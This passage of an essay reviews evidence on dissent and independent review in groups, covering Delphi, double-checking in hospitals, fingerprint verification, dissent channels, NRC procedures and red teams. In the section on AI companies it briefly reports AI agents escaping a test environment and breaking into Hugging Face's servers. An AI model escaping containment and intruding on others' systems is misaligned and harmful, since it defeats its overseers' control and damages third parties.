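Assigned dissent can also help groups that already have real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups' tendency to keep investing in something that is failing. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers then formed three-person groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation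 fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One possible reason is that the role makes criticism normal, so members with real doubts feel freer to express them. Sunstein and Hastie make the related point that the role protects its holder from the social pressure dissenters usually face.

Another option is to invite criticism from everybody, which Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*. In the American part of the study, 52 groups of five women spent twenty minutes thinking of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. The experimenters encouraged some groups to debate and criticise each other's ideas, told others not to criticise, as in ordinary brainstorming, and gave the rest no special instructions. Groups encouraged to criticise produced significantly more ideas than groups with no special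 instructions, but they didn't produce significantly more than the brainstorming groups during the discussion.

Members of these groups expressed their own opinions, even though an experimenter had invited them to be critical. An organisation may therefore be able to encourage authentic dissent without assigning anyone to disagree. Nemeth and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, in which a norm of criticism improved groups' decisions and a norm of consensus did not. Groups with the critical norm placed more value on information that only some members had.

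Sunstein and Hastie likewise prefer to bring together people who already disagree. If a group must assign the role of dissenter, they recommend giving it to several people, as in a red team, because a group is less likely to dismiss an objection when more than one person makes it.

### Choosing a plan and finding an error

These experiments didn't ask anyone to look for mistakes in a finished piece of work. The closest evidence comes from older studies summarised by Nemeth and colleagues, in which people who encountered a dissenting minority searched the material more carefully and found solutions they would otherwise have missed. Intelligence agencies use devil's advocacy and similar techniques on written analysis, which resembles a research report much more than a hiring decision does. But RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, found that American agencies had made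 little effort to check whether such techniques improved their analysts' work.

Nemeth's objection to assigned dissent may matter less when the critic has found a definite error. If a devil's advocate says that the job-training report leaves out people without jobs, the other reviewers can count the participants and see that 80 are missing, whether or not the advocate is sincere. Sincerity probably matters more when the objection depends on judgement, such as a claim that the comparison group was too different from the people who took the training.

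The advocate still has to find the error, and skill at arguing may not be enough. The statistician, if given the role, might ask whom the exclusion rule removes, which could prompt the manager to explain how staff keep the records. A finance officer might spend the whole meeting attacking the programme's costs and never get to the methods section.

The experiments may also make dissent look more useful than it would be in everyday review. In a hidden profile, the group's first choice is usually wrong, so anything that makes it reconsider is likely to help. But everyday reviewers see a lot of sound work, and a critic who has to attack everything will sometimes persuade them to reject it.

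Suppose a team reviews 100 reports, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Without a devil's advocate, it catches 70% of the flawed reports and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. If an advocate raises these figures to 80% and 10%, the team will catch two more flawed reports and wrongly reject four more sound ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate a drawback that hidden-profile experiments can't detect.

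A team that wants to use real disagreement has to find it before discussion makes it disappear. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues knew which students disagreed because each had written down a choice before talking to anyone.

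## Does it help to have people judge separately before they talk?

In Delphi, the nominal group technique and the pre-mortem, people write down their views before they hear anyone else's. Groups that use these methods have usually done better than groups that just talk, although the results depend a lot on what happens after people give their private answers. In hospitals and crime laboratories, the more basic problem is that second checkers often don't work separately from the first.

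### How the procedures hold back influence

In Delphi, members influence each other only through the coordinator's anonymous summary, which might give the average and the range of their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the group has completed a fixed number of rounds. The result is normally the average or median of the answers from the last round.

The summary can leave out the reasons behind people's answers. Suppose the three reviewers of the job-training report each estimate the chance that its main finding is right. The statistician and the finance officer say 90%, but the programme's manager doubts the earnings records and says 30%. The coordinator reports an average of 70%. The manager sees that the others are much more confident and moves up to 60%, and the other two never learn what the doubts were about. Some versions of Delphi avoid this by asking people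 with unusual answers for their reasons, which the coordinator circulates anonymously.

In the nominal group technique, members hear each other's reasons directly. They first write down their ideas alone, then take turns reading out one at a time until a chairperson has listed them all. The group then discusses the list, mainly to make sure everyone understands it. Members rank or score the ideas privately, and the chairperson adds up the results. This gets quiet members' ideas onto the list, though people may still favor a senior member's ideas because they know who suggested what.

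In a pre-mortem, members write down reasons for failure alone, then read them aloud. The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision-making, advises groups not to object to the reasons or discuss them during the reading. The group then reviews the list, sorts it into themes and decides which risks need a response. To use the method on finished work, the leader could ask reviewers to imagine that an auditor has found the report's main result to be wrong.

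### The record of Delphi and the pre-mortem

The standard review of experiments on Delphi is *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999). It compares Delphi with "statistical groups", in which researchers average the answers of people who never communicate. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Against groups that discussed the question in the ordinary way, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so a team might reasonably choose something simpler.

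A count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were. The editorial *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* also warns that few studies have tested the method's validity, and that many of those omit relevant details of how the groups worked.

The evidence on pre-mortems is thinner. In *The premortem*, Collins describes an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) that compared five ways of evaluating a plan, using 178 university students and a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a pre-mortem, imagining that the plan had already failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

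Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and even then a reviewer who becomes less confident in a flawed report still has to find the flaw. The experiment also compared ways of criticising a plan, so it provides little evidence on whether members should write their criticisms alone before sharing them.

### When seeing other people's answers narrows the range

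Delphi assumes that people can learn from each other's answers without being misled by them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Zurich (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011), in 12 sessions of 12 students sitting in separate cubicles. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006, and earned more for answers closer to the truth. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

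Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the students' estimates but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates rather than the middle, and sometimes outside it. Yet the students' confidence in their answers grew more than it did when they couldn't see anyone else's.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people estimate 80, 100 and 150, for an average of 110. After seeing each other's answers, they change them to 105, 110 and 115. The average is still 110, so it is no more accurate, but the estimates are now close together and all of them are too high.

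Lorenz and colleagues explain the arithmetic with a formula called the diversity prediction theorem:

group's squared error = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

In the example, the members' average squared error falls from about 967 to 117, because the person who said 150 was so far off. The variance falls by the same amount, from about 867 to 17, so the group's squared error is 100 both times. The members are right to think they have improved on average, but someone relying on the group's answer gains no accuracy and may trust it more because the estimates agree.

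The type of question affected the results. Guesses about quantities like these are lopsided, because a few people guess far too high and nobody can guess below zero. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, but the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged groups by the geometric mean, a kind of average that gives less weight to very large numbers, which was 174 for the murder question. The groups' error fell slightly under social influence, particularly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues think this was because averages inflated by a few huge guesses pulled the many low guesses up towards the truth.

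### When talking helps

The students in Zurich couldn't discuss the numbers they saw, but participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) could. At a public event in Buenos Aires, a speaker asked 5,180 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

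The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 people. Having a second try can't explain this, because on the four questions that the groups hadn't discussed, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3%.

Participants also seem to have done more than combine their numbers. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those from seven simple formulas, such as taking the group's median or following its most confident member. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students rated how much various methods had helped their group agree, and they rated sharing arguments and reasoning together highest.

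The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several groups. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' agreed answers was no more accurate than the average of ten first answers. Discussion had made the answers within each group more alike, as in Zurich, but it had also made different groups' answers less alike. The groups' remaining errors therefore cancelled out more when averaged. For the same reason, averaging the revised answers of people from different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging those of people from the same group.

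An organisation that sends a report to one review team relies on a single group. It would need several teams that don't talk to each other to get the benefit Navajas and colleagues found. That is practical for a major decision but hardly for every change to a computer program. The groups can be small, however. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites such findings to support using three or four human judges in AI debate experiments.

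### Why the results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. In both, contact made group members' answers more alike but did not clearly improve an individual group's answer. The improvement in Buenos Aires came from letting people exchange reasons and then combining the answers of groups that had never met.

But other experiments have found that contact between members improves a single group's estimate, and some have found that it makes it worse. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) attributes the difference to who has the most influence and where people's first guesses lie relative to the truth.

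Suppose five people estimate 70, 80, 85, 90 and 200, so their average is 105. In an open discussion, one of them will probably have more influence than the rest and pull the average towards their own estimate. If the true answer is 100, the average needs to move down, and four of the five people are below it, so a dominant member will probably pull it in the right direction. If the true answer is 120, the average needs to move up, and only one person is above it, so the discussion will probably make the group less accurate.

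Becker and colleagues tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed a question in an online chat for three minutes, and the other half spent the same time exchanging numbers in rounds, as in Delphi. Discussion made the group's average more accurate in 69% of groups when most members' first guesses were on the same side of the average as the true answer, but in only 40% when most were on the other side. The position of the first guesses mattered much less in groups that exchanged numbers, but those groups improved only 45% of the time overall, which isn't clearly different from chance.

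The most talkative person's first guess helped predict whether a discussion would improve the group's answer, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. When groups exchanged numbers instead, their answers improved if the more accurate people changed their estimates least, and got worse if the less accurate people changed theirs least. That may help explain why Delphi has done well in many studies but Lorenz and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar procedure.

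A group can see whether a few extreme guesses are distorting its average, but it can't tell how many members are on the correct side of that average without already knowing the answer. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that extreme guesses also matter. When the first guesses included a long tail of very high ones, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because this reduced the weight of the extreme guesses. Without such a tail, groups did better if everyone had similar influence.

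Becker and colleagues suggest having everybody contribute equally to a discussion. This would limit the damage that a talkative but mistaken person can do, and a chairperson can arrange it without knowing who is right.

### From estimates to flaws

Judging separately helps reviewers mainly by preserving concerns that only one of them has. If each reviewer lists concerns before the meeting, the group can follow up on all of them, including any that a reviewer would have dropped after hearing a statistician call the methods sound. When people estimate a number separately, estimates that are too high and too low can cancel out. Reviewers are usually looking for flaws instead, and combining their lists won't reveal a flaw they all missed.

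The reviewers still need to meet, because the mistake in the job-training report shows only when someone combines what the manager and the statistician know. Averaging the reviewers' confidence in the report would hide both pieces of information.

This argument extrapolates from the evidence, since the participants in Zurich and Buenos Aires were answering trivia questions. The best evidence about people who check finished work comes from hospitals and forensic laboratories.

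### Double checks in a children's hospital

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Hospitals call this an independent check if the second nurse does it without information from the first. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares some information, such as the drug or the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent.

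In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Under hospital policy, 3,563 of the doses required a double check, and nurses were not to share details of the medicine before or during a check. Nurses carried out 36 independent checks and 3,296 primed ones, and either skipped or didn't complete the rest. Reviewers who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

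The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high partly because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, other than in timing, counted as an error. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, they still found no significant benefit. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and the checks cost the hospital an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

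Double checks did seem to help when they were optional. For these medicines, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to double-check and 37 when they didn't, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming doesn't necessarily make a check useless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a double check, perhaps because they were unsure of something, and a check may help more when a nurse has a real doubt than when it is routine. But nurses chose which doses to double-check, so other differences between the doses could also explain the result.

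Two people can satisfy a two-signature policy without each making their own judgement. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's wards, describes how nurses came to use primed checks as a practical way to meet such a rule. They were short of time and colleagues, and some thought a full second check of a familiar medicine was pointless. One said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". People who review many similar changes from the same AI agent could easily come to feel the same way.

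### Do independent checks work when people really do them?

The Sydney observations included only 43 independent checks, far too few to show whether such checks prevent errors. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, covered 13 studies of very uneven quality and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors.

A randomised trial has since tested independent checks directly. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in 2026, put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulations with errors planted among the medicines. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs making independent checks caught 77.7%. The pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

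That is a real gain, but if each nurse in a pair had caught 66.3% of the errors and their misses had been independent, the pair would have caught about 89%. Some errors were presumably harder to catch, so both nurses were more likely to miss them. The trial also found evidence of "social loafing", which means making less effort when someone else shares the job. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, error detection was 26% higher when they worked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

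Independent double checks did not significantly improve error detection among these less experienced nurses. Pairs caught 67% of the errors, compared with 73% for nurses working alone. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. The second check thus added most when both nurses did the work properly, and hiding the first nurse's conclusion from the second didn't guarantee that they would.

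### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from the investigation, and the FBI wrongly matched one of them to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The authorities held Mayfield for 14 days. The FBI withdrew the match after examining the prints of another man, Ouhnane Daoud, and formally apologised, according to the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

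An FBI examiner found Mayfield's print through a computer search and judged that it matched. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit and a court-appointed expert agreed. The FBI then asked seven outside fingerprint specialists what had gone wrong. They concluded that the computer match and the pressure of a famous case had led the first examiner to expect a match, and that knowing this examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later FBI examinations. They recommended blind verification.

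The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had more time and evidence than the specialists, and gave more weight to how similar the prints were. As many as ten features of the smudged print from Spain were broadly consistent with the fingers of both men. The FBI's computer had searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest matches, so it was likely to find innocent people whose prints could confuse an examiner. One of the seven specialists had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a candidate chosen by computer.

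A blind verifier might therefore have made the same mistake. The court's expert, Kenneth Moses, agreed with the FBI, but that doesn't settle the question because he also knew what the FBI had decided. He later recalled finding eight points of similarity and then shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

The first examiner also saw a possible match too early. The Inspector General's investigators found five features that examiners had counted as evidence against Mayfield but that didn't exist on Daoud's finger. These features were blurred or ambiguous in the Spanish print, and the first examiner hadn't marked any of them when preparing it for the computer search. The investigators concluded that the examiners had seen clear features in Mayfield's print and then thought they saw the same ones in the Spanish print. An AI's verdict could influence a reviewer in the same way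 if the reviewer sees it before studying the work.

### What a blind second examiner would catch

In 2011, Ulery and colleagues published a test in which 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They made very few false matches, and the results implied that a blind check by another examiner would have caught all of them. Missed matches, where an examiner wrongly decided that two prints came from different people, were much more common.

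A follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, looked more closely at the missed matches. Its participants had originally missed 8.8% of true matches. The researchers estimated that a second examiner working blind would have contradicted 81% of these mistakes and repeated the other 19%.

If examiners' mistakes were independent, the second examiner would have repeated only about 9% of them. The difference between this and the actual rate implies an error correlation of roughly 0.1, which makes two examiners equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. This is much better than most of the effective numbers in the earlier table, and shows that people with similar training can still usefully check each other.

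Much of the benefit seems to come from taking a fresh look. When the same examiners repeated the test months later, they corrected 69.9% of their own missed matches. A second person did better, but not by much. An organisation with only one qualified reviewer might therefore gain something by having that person look again after a delay, without the notes from the first review. However, a reviewer who lacks relevant knowledge the first time will probably still lack it the second time.

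Blind checks are weaker when the material is confusing. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 test in which firearms examiners had to decide whether four bullets came from a particular gun. None of the bullets did. For three of them, about 19% of the responses were false matches, about a third correctly ruled out the gun, and nearly half were inconclusive. If one examiner made a false match, a second chosen at random would have repeated it about one time in five.

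Scurich and Albright argue that laboratories should abandon verification in which the second examiner knows the first's decision, because it reinforces mistakes while appearing to confirm the result. They also say that researchers urgently need to find out how well blind verification works.

### Hiding more than the answer

The hospital and the FBI both had second checkers, but most of them began with the first person's conclusion. A second signature is weak evidence of a separate judgement unless the checker reached a view before learning the first person's. Someone reviewing a statistical report, for example, could calculate its main result from the data before reading the report's figure.

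Even when the first examiner's conclusion is hidden, the second examiner can guess it if the laboratory sends only claimed matches for verification. To prevent this, the FBI Laboratory planned to include decoys, pairs of prints that don't match, in its blind verifications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General expected the FBI's reforms as a whole to require dramatic changes in how examiners worked.

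Reviewers of AI-generated work may get similar hints. If the job-training report reaches the finance officer only after the statistician and the manager have approved it, the officer can infer that two colleagues found nothing seriously wrong, even if their names and comments are missing. Sending the report to all three at once would remove that hint. The only drawback is that later reviewers would spend time on reports an earlier one would have rejected.

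## What has formal dissent achieved inside real organisations?

Some organisations have had formal dissent procedures for decades. Their histories show how people treat unwelcome objections when they have careers, budgets and deadlines to worry about, pressures that laboratory experiments can't reproduce. In the best-documented cases, dissenters' objections usually reached senior people but seldom changed the decision.

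### Israel's devil's advocate office

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose military intelligence service had thought war unlikely. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that Israelis partly blamed this misjudgement on the service's dominance, as it faced little competition from other analysts. Israel therefore gave two other agencies, Mossad and Shin Bet, their own analysis departments. Military intelligence also set up a unit, known as Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), to challenge its own assessments.

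Staff in the Israel Defense Forces' Devil's Advocate Unit write the challenges themselves, and the unit's head can send them directly to senior decision-makers. In September 2023, the prevailing view in Israel was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, didn't want a war. The unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before October 7 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings went in writing to all senior decision-makers in the army and government. The warnings didn't change the prevailing view, and the Hamas-led attack on October 7 killed at least 1,195 people.

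The unit's dissent was broadly right and reached people who could act on it, but it had little effect. One reason, according to Bar, is that the unit had lost officers over the years and its commander's post had dropped in rank, so by 2023 the unit was no longer relevant.

Readers may also have discounted the unit's warnings because objecting was its job. If a unit argues against every assessment, its objection to one doesn't show that it is worse than the rest. Readers have to study the arguments to judge that, and busy people may not. The warnings were also fairly general, at least as Channel 12 described them.

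People who dissented on their own initiative fared no better. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, emailed senior officers to warn that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare describes similar cases, including soldiers watching the Gaza border who reported suspicious activity and say their superiors ignored them.

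In Nemeth's experiments, authentic dissenters made people think more than devil's advocates did. But those dissenters appeared to be ordinary members of the group, whereas the Israeli soldiers were junior staff contradicting their superiors. Many other things also went wrong before October 7, so taking these warnings seriously might not have prevented the attack.

### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department lets its American employees and those of the aid agency USAID send senior officials messages disagreeing with foreign policy. The rules, in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), promise "serious, high-level review and response" and forbid reprisals against a message's author. The department's policy planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and send a substantive reply within 30 to 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department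 of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017).

The department didn't offer all of this at first. In February 1971, it told officers they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". But The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports that the department didn't specify who should receive the statement or what they should do with it. The head of the Open Forum, a group inside the department that encouraged new ideas, objected to later draft procedures because they didn't require the department to act on dissents. The Open Forum wanted an office that would respond to each dissent's recommendations. When the department formally created the channel in April 1972, it made the policy planning staff responsible for acting on messages.

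Employees sent more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the few messages available to the public have rarely affected policy. In 1971, Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, joined staff in protesting US inaction over mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and pressed to have Blood reassigned to Washington. Later messages opposing the Iraq war, American policy on Syria and the 2017 travel ban do not seem to have changed policy either, although nearly 1,000 employees reportedly protested the ban.

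The main exception is a leaked 1992 message about Bosnia, which some people credit with helping bring about the Dayton peace accords. The accords came three years later, after much else had happened, so it is hard to know how much the message contributed.

The Foreign Service Journal reports that recent dissent messages at the State Department have led to new policies and changes to existing ones, but the messages are still classified, so outsiders can't check. Most dissenters want confidentiality, and those whose advice the department accepts have little reason to leak it. The public record could therefore make the dissent channel look less effective than it is.

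In March 2025, State Department and USAID officers used the channel to send a message opposing the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID. Hundreds of officials signed it, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable Urging Rubio to Stop*. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. Ten of the officers behind the message later received an award for constructive dissent, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026).

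Manual text that the State Department (2026) issued in January 2026 still includes the channel. But some diplomats now describe pressure well before anyone writes a formal dissent. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey with 1,061 responses, some respondents reported that embassy dispatches had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The association is a union in open conflict with the administration, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. If these reports are accurate, though, senior officials may never see the facts they would need to judge a dissent.

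### Differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has a more elaborate system. An employee who is working on a draft and disagrees with it can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, any employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion", except for a few political and temporary staff. The NRC (2023) directive on differing professional opinions sets out the steps:

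1. The objector normally discusses the disagreement with a manager first, then describes it in writing, including what could happen if the agency does nothing and what it could do instead.
2. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the objection. One member normally comes from a list that the objector supplies, and no member should have authority over the objector.
3. The panel and the objector agree on a written statement of the issues. The panel investigates them and reports its conclusions, without taking the objector's motives or qualifications into account.
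4. A senior manager makes the decision. The manager can reject the panel's advice but must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to understand the reasons.
5. The objector can appeal. If the manager orders changes, the agency sets a completion date for each one.

The panel has to address the substance of an objection. For example, an objector complained that an inspection report about a nuclear plant in Washington State omitted who had first identified a problem there. In the *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel went back to the relevant section, concluded that the plant's operator had identified the problem, and rejected that part of the objection. The objector may have disagreed but could see how the panel had reached its conclusion.

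It is less clear how often the process changes a decision. NRC employees filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014, and the agency issued 24 decisions (NRC, 2014). It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt that management had heard them, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. These responses are encouraging, but "added value" could mean anything from a reversal to a better explanation of the original position. The survey also excluded objectors who had left the agency.

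In the internal review *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) found wide agreement among those interviewed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision. Employees who had filed objections worried mainly about whether the procedures were effective, while the managers who ruled on those objections worried mainly about the time the procedures took. Harrison also warns against counting objections to measure success, since the number could fall because managers are resolving disagreements informally or because employees are afraid to object.

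Fear seems to be part of the problem. In the NRC's 2014 figures, 18% of employees worried that using the process could harm their careers, and another 46% were unsure. A later study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal might keep employees quiet, though the data didn't show that reprisals were widespread. Lochbaum (2018), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, drew a harsher conclusion from the same study in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Only 68% of employees in a 2015 survey had said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The two readings are compatible, because a few reprisals can frighten many people.

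The NRC has since tried to make the process much faster. It had aimed to decide on differing professional opinions within 135 business days, or about six months, and sometimes missed that target. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the new target is 11 to 21 business days. The agency will rank objections by their importance to safety and check whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Staff who review an objection will work on nothing else until they finish.

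Faster answers could make dissent more useful, since a good objection may be worthless if the reply comes after everyone has acted on the decision. But a panel with three weeks may miss things it would have found in six months. In two trials of the faster approach, the NRC resolved non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. Two trials are too few to show whether the answers were as good.

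### Testing intelligence agencies' techniques

Intelligence agencies also try to build disagreement into each analyst's work. One of their best-known techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists several possible explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. The analyst should then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

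Suppose a reviewer applies this method to the job-training report. The training may have raised earnings, or the report may have left out people who earned nothing. The report's $600 advantage is consistent with both explanations, so it shouldn't count for much. Tax files showing that the 80 missing participants earned nothing would be strong evidence against the first explanation. The method could therefore keep the reviewer from being impressed by the $600, but only if the reviewer thinks of the second explanation.

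Controlled experiments on the technique have had disappointing results. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task where the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Analysts trained in the technique didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The technique may also have made analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith (2020), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias.

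Simple arithmetic worked better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The improvement came from combining judgements that people had made separately, as in the experiments on estimation.

These tests involved individuals working on short, artificial problems. The technique might still help a team, because a written table of hypotheses and evidence lets colleagues see where they disagree. But making people consider alternatives is clearly not enough for a formal method to improve their judgement.

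### Red teams

Red teams sometimes produce results that are harder to dismiss than an argument. In 2015, leaked figures showed that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the acting head of the agency responsible and ordered more training. In similar tests two years later, screeners reportedly still failed about 80% of the time. The red team got the people in charge to respond, but their response apparently didn't solve the problem.

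Organisers can also change the rules after an embarrassing result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and "sank" much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper's forces could do next. They had some reason to continue, because they had other things to test and hundreds of troops were waiting. But the restrictions made the rest of the exercise a weaker test of the plan, and Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest.

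A red team that keeps breaking in has clearly found weaknesses, but to learn whether red teams make organisations safer, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without one, or follow what happens after each attack. Most of the public evidence consists of individual stories instead.

### Inside AI companies

AI developers have written some forms of internal challenge into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of employees reviews the risks of new models and advises the company's leaders, who can reject the advice. Employees can also report possible breaches of the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in October 2024, lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the executive responsible for the policy, and provides a way to take complaints about that executive to the board.

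Such channels are better suited to an employee who thinks the company has broken its own rules than to a researcher who thinks it followed them but misjudged the evidence. Neither document contains anything like the NRC's system, in which a panel investigates a technical disagreement and the objector receives a reasoned reply.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge disagreements between safety staff and their employer. Chan (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't describe the breaches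 in detail.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

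The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as an excuse to remove critics. This also isn't clearly a case where a formal dissent procedure failed, because the three wrote their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about dismissals that had already happened.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, since colleagues may not know what they were allowed to share. A company that wants its staff to work with outside evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing with them in writing beforehand on what they may share.

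### What the famous cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often formal dissent works, because investigators look for ignored warnings after an attack or accident but hold no inquiry when dissent prevents one.

Studying failures alone can't show how often an organisation acts on correct objections. Suppose an agency receives 100 written objections over ten years, and 20 of them are right. It acts on 15 of those and prevents the harm, but ignores the other five, and each leads to a public failure. Someone who studies the failures will find five correct objections, all ignored, and may conclude that the agency never listens, even though it acted on three-quarters of the correct objections. An agency that received only five correct objections and ignored them all would leave the same five failures.

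Investigators also know which warnings turned out to be right, while decision-makers had to pick them out from the wrong ones, such as most of the other 80 objections in this example. The reports of the Israeli warnings don't show how often the devil's advocate unit had raised false alarms in earlier years, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable its readers were.

There is usually no comparison group either. Perhaps the NRC would have made the same 24 decisions after an ordinary conversation between the objector and a manager. The procedure might also have effects that nobody records, such as making managers more careful because they know someone could challenge them in writing.

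### Making somebody answer

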